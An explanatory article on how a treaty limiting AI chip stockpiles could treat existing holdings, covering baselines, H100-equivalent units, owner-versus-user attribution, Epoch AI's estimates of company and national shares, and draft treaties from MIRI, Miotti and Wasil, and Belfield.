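# Who Would Gain if a Treaty Let Existing AI Chip Holdings Stand

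## What a limit on AI chip stocks would count

A stockpile limit on AI chips is a treaty cap on the chips, or the computing power, that a state or company may hold. AI chips are processors made for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. No such treaty exists. After their September 2026 summit, the United States and China agreed only to keep talking and to open a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. The experts in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the American broadcaster VOA, did not expect the two governments to take up comprehensive AI governance. Researchers wrote the draft treaties that deal with chips.

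Any government that wanted to limit AI chip stocks would have to decide what happens to chips that companies already own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public data project, estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own most of the world's AI computing power. If everyone may keep what they have, the parties will start with very unequal holdings.

### Why a treaty might limit chips

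Developers train a large AI model by running data through it on many chips at once, often for weeks or months, and adjusting its internal numbers. Serving the finished model to customers also takes chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that chips are practical to police because they are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. The four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. They think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100 chips.

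The AI supply chain is also concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts one to three companies at many of its steps, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

A treaty can use chips in two ways, and it is easy to confuse them. It can cap the size of a single training run, or it can cap the stock of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying AI agreements, notes the matching choice of units: a threshold can be a total number of operations (FLOP) or a processing speed (FLOP per second). A training run is an amount of work. A stock of chips is a speed at which its holder can work. The two are linked by simple arithmetic:

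operations done = number of chips × rated speed × share of that speed in use × time

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their rated 8-bit speed, would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. On the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in under three hours. A cap on training runs leaves a party free to own any number of chips, but a party with a great many could break the cap before anyone had time to react. Arms control specialists call this breakout, and it is the main reason to care about the stock itself.

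A stock limit does not restrict what the holder does with the chips, and a fixed stock becomes more useful as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. At that pace, after two years a holder of 5 units could train a model as capable as one that would have taken 45 units at the start.

### Grandfathering and the baseline

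Grandfathering lets holders keep what they had before a limit began, so past holdings set future entitlements. The baseline is the declared holdings used to calculate each party's limit. As an example, three invented states hold 80, 15 and 5 units of computing power.

| | Holds today | Freeze | 20 per cent cut for all | Equal shares of the same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 80 | 80 | 64 | 33.3 |
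| State B | 15 | 15 | 12 | 33.3 |
| State C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 33.3 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

The freeze is plain grandfathering. The percentage cut is also grandfathering, at a lower level. State A gives up 16 units, more than State B ever had, but still holds 80 per cent of the total and more than five times as much as B. Only equal shares would set limits that don't depend on existing holdings. State A would then have to shed almost 47 units. State C would be allowed to add 28, but would still have to find the money and a seller.

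Growth works the same way as cuts. If the treaty let every party expand by 10 per cent of its baseline, State A could add 8 units, which is more than State C's entire stock.

"Grandfathering" can mean exempting the physical chips that exist on the cut-off date, or turning the baseline into a lasting quota with a right to replace old chips. The difference matters a great deal to State A because AI chips typically last only a few years. An exemption would gradually lose its effect, while a quota would preserve the original shares for as long as the treaty ran.

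Cold War treaties offer precedents for a freeze and for equal ceilings, both of which Scher and colleagues describe. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of strategic ballistic missile launchers. The 1991 START treaty limited Washington and Moscow to 6,000 deployed warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers, so each had to phase out more than four thousand warheads. Both sides could accept an equal ceiling because they were giving up warheads on a similar scale, but the chip stocks of State A and State B are far from equal.

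Negotiators would therefore fight over the baseline. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. This is a prediction about a negotiation that has not happened, but if it is right, a permanent quota based on today's holdings would be about the hardest kind of limit to get Beijing to accept.

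### Adding up different chips

A count of chips would be nearly useless as a limit, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. The usual answer is the H100-equivalent, a unit of computing power equal to one H100. Epoch AI calculates it as follows:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Under a limit on the number of chips, an owner could replace a million H100s with a million TPUv7s and more than double its computing power without exceeding the limit.

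MIRI's draft agreement instead defines the unit as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This gives the same count as Epoch AI's rule for chips that, like the H100, run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic. The counts can differ for a chip with no 8-bit mode. Epoch AI then uses the chip's 16-bit speed, and if that is still divided by the H100's 8-bit speed, a chip that counts as one unit under MIRI's rule counts as about half a unit. Negotiators would have to settle on a rule before anyone declared their chips, because the choice could change a state's baseline even if its holdings stayed the same.

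The main weakness of the unit is that it measures a chip's peak speed. The performance an owner actually gets also depends on the chip's memory, the links between chips, the software and how much of the day the chip is busy. The 50 per cent in the MIRI calculation above is an assumption that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. If two states each declared one million H100-equivalents, and one ran them at 50 per cent of peak and the other at 25, their holdings would count as equal under the treaty even though the first state got twice as much work from its chips.

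Rated speed still has a practical advantage for a treaty because an inspector can check it from the model and number of chips. Utilisation changes from week to week, and an owner could lower it on purpose before a count. Scher and colleagues accept the simplification because they consider other features, such as memory, less important than operations per second.

### Owner, host and user

The owner is the company that holds the chips, the host is the state where they are located, and the user is the company that runs its work on them. The owner and user are often from the host state, but they don't have to be. For example, an American cloud company (the owner) could install 50,000 AI chips in a data centre in Brazil (the host) and rent all of them to a Japanese AI developer (the user).

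Which state's baseline includes the 50,000 chips depends on the attribution rule, which assigns each chip to a state. A rule based on location assigns them to Brazil, one based on the owner's headquarters to the United States, and one based on use to Japan. There is an argument for each rule. Brazil can send in inspectors or cut the power, the US government can give orders to the company that owns the chips, and the Japanese developer is the one using them to train a model.

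Epoch AI counts chips by owner, so it credits rented chips to the cloud company. Its ownership estimates do not cover where the chips are. It assigns ownership without strict legal or financial tests, because outside investors or the data centre's developer may own part of the hardware through a joint venture. That is reasonable for research, but a treaty would need a firmer rule. Otherwise, the partners in a joint venture could each declare the same chips, or all leave them undeclared.

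### What the drafts do with existing chips

The most detailed text is MIRI's draft treaty, which has two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the other version is in MIRI's November 2025 paper. Both would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and regulate "covered chip clusters", which are sets of chips that stand together or are connected by a fast network and have a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover almost every business user and very few private individuals.

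Article V requires each party to find and inventory the existing chip clusters in its jurisdiction within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, and to consolidate them in declared sites open to monitoring. By the same deadline, each party must submit a register, which it must then update at least every 90 days. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

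The paper's notes describe "consolidating" chips as something milder than confiscation. Large data centres may stay where they are, under private ownership. Smaller clusters might have to move into a bigger facility, but their owners would keep using them remotely.

Neither Article V nor Article VI, in either version, assigns a share of chips to any state or company. Article V requires a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and connections to each other, but not their owners. If negotiators later wanted a baseline, the register would give them one by host state, assuming that "jurisdiction" means territory. To get one by company, they would have to add owners to the register.

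Article VI covers new production. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and sales between parties would carry a presumption of approval. The website version sets no limit on output. In the paper's version, an Executive Council may limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The council would at first consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus. The stated aim is to leave room for replacing ageing chips and for modest expansion. The paper does not specify how parties would divide a limited output.

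The result is grandfathering by default. Holders keep their chips because the draft does not require them to give any up, and the market allocates new ones. In the invented example, if the Council allowed 10 extra units a year, State A could buy all 10. States B and C would presumably then ask for an allocation rule, and the argument over the baseline would begin.

Under this draft, holders would keep their chips but have much less freedom to use them. They could run existing models, but not train new ones above the threshold. If inspectors could not verify what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Under the If Anyone Builds It text, a state that left the treaty would also have to surrender its clusters or permanently disable them.

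Scher and colleagues considered having governments decommission existing chips and the supply chain behind them, in which case a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the permissive version as a compromise between safety and what governments might accept. They also note, in discussing the centralisation of chips, that the American government can take private property for public purposes only if it pays appropriate compensation. The compensation would probably be far larger under a treaty that made American owners give up most of their chips.

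Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence would cap the computation used to train AI systems. It would prohibit systems trained with more than 10^24 operations and regulate those above 10^21, with a review of the thresholds at least once a year. States would report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware, but the draft sets no ceiling on what they hold. States A, B and C would face the same cap, and no baseline would be needed.

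Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would control access to new chips. Modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would bar members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. Compliant states could keep accumulating chips. Belfield concedes that critics may see an unfair divide between states that are allowed the chips and states that are not, and he names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as importers that could resent it. He is not very concerned about existing stocks. He thinks that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is out of date within years or even months, and that a company cut off from new chips soon becomes unable to compete.

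MIRI disagrees with Belfield about how much the old chips matter. It accepts that new production may soon dwarf the existing stock, but it sees the danger in the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Belfield is concerned with who stays competitive, and for that purpose a baseline of ageing hardware loses value quickly unless it carries a right to buy replacements. MIRI's concern is a secret training run, which could still use a warehouse of three-year-old chips.

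## Which companies own the chips and which rent them

A baseline could count the chips each company owns or the chips it uses. Epoch AI's estimates of the two differ a lot. Google owns more AI computing power than any other company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, probably used more than any other AI developer at the end of 2025 but owns hardly any of the chips it runs on.

### From sales revenue to chip counts

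Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the sellers. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which supplies Google with TPUs, report their revenue every quarter. Epoch AI combines these reports with estimates of average chip prices to work out how many chips they sold, then splits the chips among the buyers.

Google owned all TPUs up to the end of 2025, and Amazon owns all its Trainium chips. Epoch AI assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. For AMD, it relies on the research firm Omdia, which estimated that Meta bought about 50 per cent of AMD's main AI chip in 2024, Microsoft about 30 per cent and Oracle just over 10 per cent. Epoch AI isn't confident in these shares, and for 2025 it uses a range of 30 to 60 per cent for Meta.

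Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI computing power, but their owners are harder to identify because Nvidia has many customers. The company often tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its biggest customers. For most of 2025, about 50 per cent came from "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Adding Meta, which has no cloud business, brings the share to roughly 60 per cent. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia reported slightly over 50 per cent for its top five customers, including Meta, so the five companies' share had fallen from the earlier 60 per cent.

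The five American hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-centre fleets, are Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide Nvidia's sales among them. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta at 9.3, Amazon at 7.5 and Google's parent company Alphabet at 5.6. Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000.

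Bloomberg's percentages need correcting because they are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes products such as gaming chips. Data-centre products brought in about 88 per cent of that revenue in 2024. If Microsoft bought only data-centre products, its 19 per cent share of total revenue equals 21 to 22 per cent of data-centre revenue.

Epoch AI then checks the shares against the companies' capital spending. If Meta had still accounted for 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, the share of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen that year. This is hard to believe, because Meta's total spending was growing fast, presumably because of AI. A figure of 13 to 14 per cent is more plausible. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, around half of Meta's $72 billion, which on its own would suggest that Oracle accounted for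 about 6 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. But Oracle leases its buildings and spends most of the money on computing equipment, so Epoch AI raises the estimate to 7 or 8 per cent.

The resulting shares for 2025 are 21 per cent for Microsoft, about 13 for Meta, about 9 each for Amazon and Google, and 7 or 8 for Oracle. These shares matter more than those for earlier years, because Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. But the analysts' estimates date from 2024 and early 2025, so Epoch AI had to fit the 2025 shares to Nvidia's disclosures and the capital spending figures.

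### The price discount and the simulation

Hyperscalers pay less per chip than other buyers, so their share of the chips is slightly higher than their share of the revenue. Epoch AI cites a report that they pay 5 to 10 per cent less for servers than smaller cloud companies do. Let d be the discount and h the hyperscalers' share of the market. A hyperscaler pays the full price × (1 − d). The average price across all buyers is the full price × (1 − h×d). Dividing the average price by the hyperscaler's price gives the correction:

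chips bought ÷ chips the same money would buy at the average price = (1 − h×d) / (1 − d)

With h at 50 per cent, the two ends of the range are:

- d = 5 per cent: (1 − 0.025) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.975 / 0.95 = 1.026
- d = 10 per cent: (1 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.95 / 0.90 = 1.056

A hyperscaler can therefore buy between 1,026,000 and 1,056,000 chips for the sum that would buy a million at the average price. The formula's h is a share of chips, while Nvidia's 50 per cent is a share of revenue. At a 10 per cent discount, half of the revenue buys 52.6 per cent of the chips, which lowers the factor negligibly, from 1.056 to 1.053.

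The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a value for each uncertain input, such as the number of chips Nvidia sold or Microsoft's share of them, calculates every company's holdings, and repeats this many times. The headline figure is the median result, and the range covers the middle 90 per cent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google holds 4.98 million H100-equivalents (range 4.25 to 5.85 million) and Meta 2.31 million (range 1.87 to 2.84 million).

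The range of estimates for Google's stock is 1.6 million units wide, more than Oracle's entire estimated stock. A treaty would set baselines from declarations and inspections, but rivals relying on outside estimates like these could not tell whether Google had left half a million units out of its declaration.

The ranking can be reliable even when the ranges overlap. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, part of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold altogether. If the true number is higher than the estimate, all of Nvidia's big customers own more than the headline figures suggest, and their order may stay the same.

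Epoch AI estimates CoreWeave's and xAI's chip holdings from their data centres instead of from sales. CoreWeave is the largest neocloud, a newer kind of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. It disclosed 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024 and 850 megawatts of power capacity for computing at the end of 2025. Using the power draw of each type of chip, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, or 852,000 including chips it had bought but not yet installed. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which has since merged into SpaceX and become SpaceXAI, had about 550,000 at its two data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and 2.

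These figures are not quite comparable with those for the hyperscalers. A chip enters Google's or Microsoft's total when the vendor books the sale, even if the chip is still with the company assembling the server. Most of xAI's chips enter its total only when they start running, so xAI looks somewhat smaller relative to Google than it was.

### The owners at the end of 2025

Epoch AI calculates that the five hyperscalers held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. It left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data were not yet final.

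The table lists the holdings of the seven largest owners that Epoch AI tracks by name. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), an article about Epoch AI's dataset. The shares are percentages of the world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents given in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

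| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of the world total (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25.0 | 625 |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17.5 | 306 |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12.5 | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11.5 | 132 |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5.0 | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4.3 | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 2.8 | 8 |
| All other owners | about 4.3 million | 21.5 | 0 to 92 |

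Google owes its lead to its own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents. Without them, Google would own about 1.2 million, only a little more than Oracle. Google would therefore have more at stake than any other company in how a treaty converts TPUs into a common unit. Meta and Microsoft also design chips, but Epoch AI leaves these out because the numbers are much smaller than Google's or Amazon's. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, so its holdings are somewhat larger than the table shows.

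The last row includes Chinese companies, which together hold just over 5 per cent. It also includes dozens of smaller neoclouds, research organisations such as the American national laboratories, and companies that buy chips for their own use. Tesla, for example, reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025.

Like Epoch AI, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts chips by owner or operator and does not count them again for the companies that rent them. But its chip counts cover only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, so they exclude the TPUs that put Google in first place.

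### Why other totals are in circulation

Epoch AI has also written that the five companies control "about two-thirds" of the world's computing power, up from about 60 per cent at the start of 2024. Both figures are three or four points below those in the 71 per cent calculation, so the most likely explanation for the difference is that Epoch AI revised the whole series.

Four days after the dataset came out, Network World put the five companies' share at "more than 60%". That is true but too low to be useful, because its own figures for the companies add up to about 14.3 million H100-equivalents, or 71 per cent of 20 million.

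These totals cover all AI chips. Epoch AI puts the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia chips alone at around 60 per cent, which is lower because it leaves out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

On a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, the difference between two-thirds and 71 per cent is about 870,000, which is about the size of CoreWeave's entire fleet. A treaty that set quotas as percentages of the world total could not round off a difference that large.

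### How concentrated ownership is

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of each owner's squared percentage share. Squaring gives large owners extra weight. The index is 10,000 if one owner holds everything and 1,000 if ten owners hold equal shares.

The seven named companies contribute 1,270 to the index. The other owners add very little if they are all tiny. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner in the world, so none of them is likely to hold more than its 4.3 per cent. If they were all that large, they would add 92. The index is therefore between about 1,270 and 1,360, which is about what it would be if seven or eight companies of equal size owned all the chips.

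No company is close to a monopoly. Google contributes almost half of the index but owns only a quarter of the chips. The three hypothetical states in the freeze example, with 80, 15 and 5 units, would have an index of 6,650. The real index would also rise steeply if a treaty counted chips by state instead of by company, because all seven companies in the table are American.

### Who uses the chips

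OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's main suppliers were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's were Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers had in December 2025 for research, training and serving their models.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the chips |
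|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported of the three largest. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using Nvidia's sales mix and the power each type of chip needs. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for the year and got a similar result, 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

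Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo from a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Trainium chips and TPUs. The memo may also be wrong. Epoch AI uses a wider range for Anthropic to allow for this uncertainty.

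Epoch AI estimates how many chips Google DeepMind used by starting with the 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owns. It assumes that 69 per cent of them, or 3.42 million, were running by the end of the year, and that DeepMind used 46 per cent of those. The 46 per cent figure is partly guesswork, and Epoch AI thinks the share could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. A similar calculation for Meta assigns about half of its running chips to its AI lab. Meta used most of the others to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks.

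The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, assuming that chips are installed and running about three months after they are sold. On that basis, the five developers used 38 per cent of the total. If the delay were six months, only 12 million would have been running, and the five developers' share would be about half.

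Most of the world's AI chips are therefore used for work other than developing or serving the leading models, such as running recommendation systems or models for images, biology and robots. Smaller developers use some of them too. A freeze on the total stock would not immediately stop OpenAI from growing, because it could still outbid other users for existing chips.

### Whether the owner, the user or the state holds the entitlement

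If a treaty froze holdings at their level on 31 December 2025, each company's baseline would depend heavily on whether the right to keep running a chip went to its owner or its user. The table uses Epoch AI's median estimates.

| Company | Baseline if owners hold the entitlement | Baseline if users hold it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | almost nothing | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | almost nothing | 1.2 million |
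| Google | 5.0 million | about 2.3 million |
| Meta | 2.3 million | about 1.8 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 million | 0.6 million |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | small |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | small |

Google's figure in the last column comes from its 3.42 million running H100-equivalents. About half served Google Cloud, and Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models took 35 per cent of that half. This leaves about 1.1 million for outside customers and 2.3 million for Google itself. Google also owned about 1.6 million that were not yet running, which a rule based on use would leave out of every company's baseline.

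If owners held the entitlement, the cloud companies would be renting out chips in a market where no one could add more. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep renting, but when their contracts ran out they would have to accept the terms on offer. Even without a treaty, GPU rental prices rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. From October 2026, Google is to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or around 280,000 H100-equivalents, which is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. For the long contracts that Meta signed in 2025, Epoch AI assumes $1.20 to $1.50. The contracts differ in length and perhaps in what they include, so scarcity may explain only part of the gap.

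Anthropic would have a further problem, because the companies that rent it chips also compete with it. Google needs chips for DeepMind, and Amazon has its own AI division. Google can supply both Anthropic and DeepMind while its stock of chips is growing, but under a fixed limit, every chip it rents to Anthropic would be unavailable to DeepMind. OpenAI would be in a slightly better position, since its suppliers Oracle and CoreWeave make their money from AI chips mainly by renting them out.

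If users held the entitlement, OpenAI could take its 1.7 million units to another cloud provider when a contract ended. Oracle would then have a data center full of chips that it could not legally run until it found a customer with unused entitlement. Oracle and CoreWeave would surely object, because they paid for the chips and took the risk that demand would collapse.

A rule based on use would also be hard to apply, because a chip can have several users. Microsoft, which almost certainly accounted for 72 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, rents chips from CoreWeave and other neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers. If one of those customers is an AI developer, CoreWeave owns the chip, Microsoft rents it and the developer runs a model on it. A treaty would have to specify whether Microsoft or the developer counts as the user.

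Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that OpenAI does not control. Epoch AI thinks these chips could increase OpenAI's total by as much as 25 per cent. Counting them could therefore raise OpenAI's baseline from 1.7 million to about 2.2 million without any chips being transferred.

A data center's user can also change suddenly. At the end of 2025, xAI was using all of Colossus 1, which holds about 280,000 H100-equivalents. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, together with part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. If a treaty set baselines by use, Colossus 1 would count toward SpaceXAI's baseline at the end of 2025 but toward Anthropic's after the handover. Under the owner rule, it would count toward SpaceX's on both dates.

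If a treaty counted chips by user, a large company could exploit the rule. Google decides how many of its chips DeepMind gets, and an inspector would have trouble proving that Google had moved some on paper just before the count. Ownership is much easier to check because there are invoices, delivery records and serial numbers. For this reason alone, negotiators would probably prefer to count chips by owner.

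They could also give the whole entitlement to each government to divide up. MIRI's draft would allow this, since its register does not name the chips' owners. All the companies in the table are American, so choosing between owners and users would change the American total only where an American company rents chips to or from a foreign one. Oracle, for example, rents chips to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, reportedly in data centres outside China.

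Within the United States, the outcome would then depend on the federal government, which could confirm the owners' rights, auction them, or reserve some of the chips for uses it considered important. OpenAI and Anthropic might do better than under an owner rule, because they could argue that the country's position in AI depends on them. Meta could do worse, because about half of its running chips mostly serve recommendations and advertising, which a government short of chips might well give the lowest priority.

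### Joint ventures, loans and long leases

It is not always obvious who owns the chips. xAI and outside investors own Colossus 2 together, but Epoch AI credits all of it to xAI for simplicity. Colossus 2 made up about half of xAI's 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the investors held 40 per cent and a treaty divided the chips by ownership stake, xAI's baseline would shrink by about 110,000 H100-equivalents. Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will also have outside co-owners.

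Stargate Abilene, a data-centre campus in Texas, involves at least four companies. Oracle is reportedly buying all the computing equipment, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, and OpenAI uses the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had around 510,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. These would count as Oracle's under the owner rule and OpenAI's under the user rule. But if the treaty required the site's owner to declare the chips, Crusoe and Blue Owl would do so, and someone would have to make sure that Oracle didn't declare them again.

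Loans also complicate the owner rule. Technology companies can use AI chips as collateral, so the lender may take the chips if the borrower stops paying. Under a stock limit, the lender would also want the entitlement to run the chips, or the right to sell them to someone who could. If the entitlement stayed with the bankrupt borrower, the lender would hold chips that were illegal to switch on. Lenders would anticipate this and charge more for the loans or refuse them. A treaty could avoid the problem by making the entitlement follow the chip, but then a lender that took over the chips of several bankrupt companies could become a large holder without planning to.

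Long leases make the distinction between owning and renting chips less clear. OpenAI reportedly gets most of its computing power through long-term contracts, for which five years is a typical length. Meta's deal with CoreWeave runs to the end of 2031. Since AI chips typically last only a few years, a company that rents one for five years may use up most of its working life. The owner gets back an old chip of little value, but under the owner rule it also keeps a valuable right to replace that chip. A treaty could count such a lease as ownership. The parties would then need to agree on a minimum lease length, and companies would start writing contracts to fall just above or below it.

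### Developers that plan to buy their own chips

Anthropic is about to become a large-scale chip owner. According to Epoch AI, it ordered $21 billion worth of Google's TPUv7 chips through Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of one gigawatt of TPU capacity for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, they would equal about 1.4 million H100s, more than all the computing power Anthropic used at the end of 2025 and more than Oracle owned at the time.

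Under an owner rule, these purchases would take Anthropic from holding almost no chips to being one of the largest holders, if it owns the chips once they are running. The order appears to be linked to a data centre that the cloud company Fluidstack is developing with Anthropic, and Epoch AI describes that project's ownership structure as complicated.

Google used to rent out its TPUs but not sell them. The industry research firm SemiAnalysis expects Anthropic to be the first of several outside buyers, followed by Meta, xAI and possibly OpenAI. Under a treaty, every TPU Google sells would count towards the buyer's baseline, so Google would have a reason to stop selling and go back to only renting.

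OpenAI is further behind in owning chips. It has signed deals to use AMD's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and a custom chip from Broadcom, and Epoch AI notes reports that it is interested in investing in its own computing power. SemiAnalysis claims that competition between chip makers saved OpenAI around 30 per cent on its computing fleet before it had deployed any of Google's TPUs, because it could have bought them. A limit on chip holdings would weaken OpenAI's threat to buy from a rival supplier, because it would not be allowed to keep those chips unless it had its own entitlement.

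## How large the American share is under different counting rules

The most quoted estimate gives the United States 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 per cent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) produced it by assigning each machine to the country where it is located. Other estimates of the American share range from 41 to 93 per cent. They differ in what they count, as well as in date and quality.

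### The 75 per cent figure

Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a group of AI chips on a single campus that can support the training of large models. They included a system if it had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system when it started running. They searched news articles, company announcements and existing lists, and found about 500 such systems from 2019 to early 2025.

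The team estimates that the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. It includes about half of Meta's computing power but none of Apple's. It also includes few of Google's TPUs, because Google publishes little about where it installs them. Governments disclose more about their machines than companies do. The team still considers the national shares reliable because it could check them against other data.

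The sample is so small that a single site can change the national shares. xAI's Colossus, the largest machine in the dataset, made up 22 per cent of the American total. Without it, the American share would fall from 75 to 70 per cent. If the team had missed a Chinese machine of the same size, the correct shares would be 64 per cent for the United States and 28 per cent for China.

The American share also depends on the unit used to measure computing power. Pilz and colleagues calculated the 75 per cent in 16-bit operations per second and also give totals in H100-equivalents. The table converts the 16-bit totals into the unit used in MIRI's draft treaty.

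| Systems in the dataset, March 2025 | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| In MIRI's 16-bit units | 919,000 | 192,000 | 4.8 times |
| In H100-equivalents | 850,000 | 110,000 | 7.7 times |

The paper gives the lead in H100-equivalents as almost nine times, which does not match its own totals. China does worse in the second row because most of the chips in the Chinese systems apparently had no faster 8-bit mode. If the chips in the remaining countries resembled those in the European Union, the American share in H100-equivalents would be about 80 per cent and the Chinese share about 10. Changing the unit would therefore reduce China's share by a third.

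China's share of the dataset has also varied widely, from about 20 per cent at the start of 2019 to about 40 per cent at the start of 2022 and 15 per cent by March 2025. Pilz and colleagues do not know whether the peak was real or an artefact of their low coverage. It may partly reflect their decision to count Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese machine with more than 100,000 processors that ranked among the ten most powerful of its time. They hesitated to include it because its processors mainly do the work of ordinary CPUs. The 2022 peak would therefore be weak evidence if Beijing cited its past share to claim a larger baseline.

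Outsiders cannot recompute the Chinese share exactly. Epoch AI, which maintained the dataset, withheld the names of the Chinese entries and rounded their chip counts to one significant figure to protect its sources. A cluster of 14,000 chips appears as 10,000, and one of 16,000 as 20,000. Epoch AI last updated the dataset in March 2026 and has since replaced it with a database of data centres.

The 75 per cent figure was already out of date by then. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Suppose the stock was 100 units at the start of that year, with 75 of them in the United States, and another 200 were added. The American share would have risen to 85 per cent by December if 90 per cent of the new units went to American sites, but fallen to 65 per cent if only 60 per cent did.

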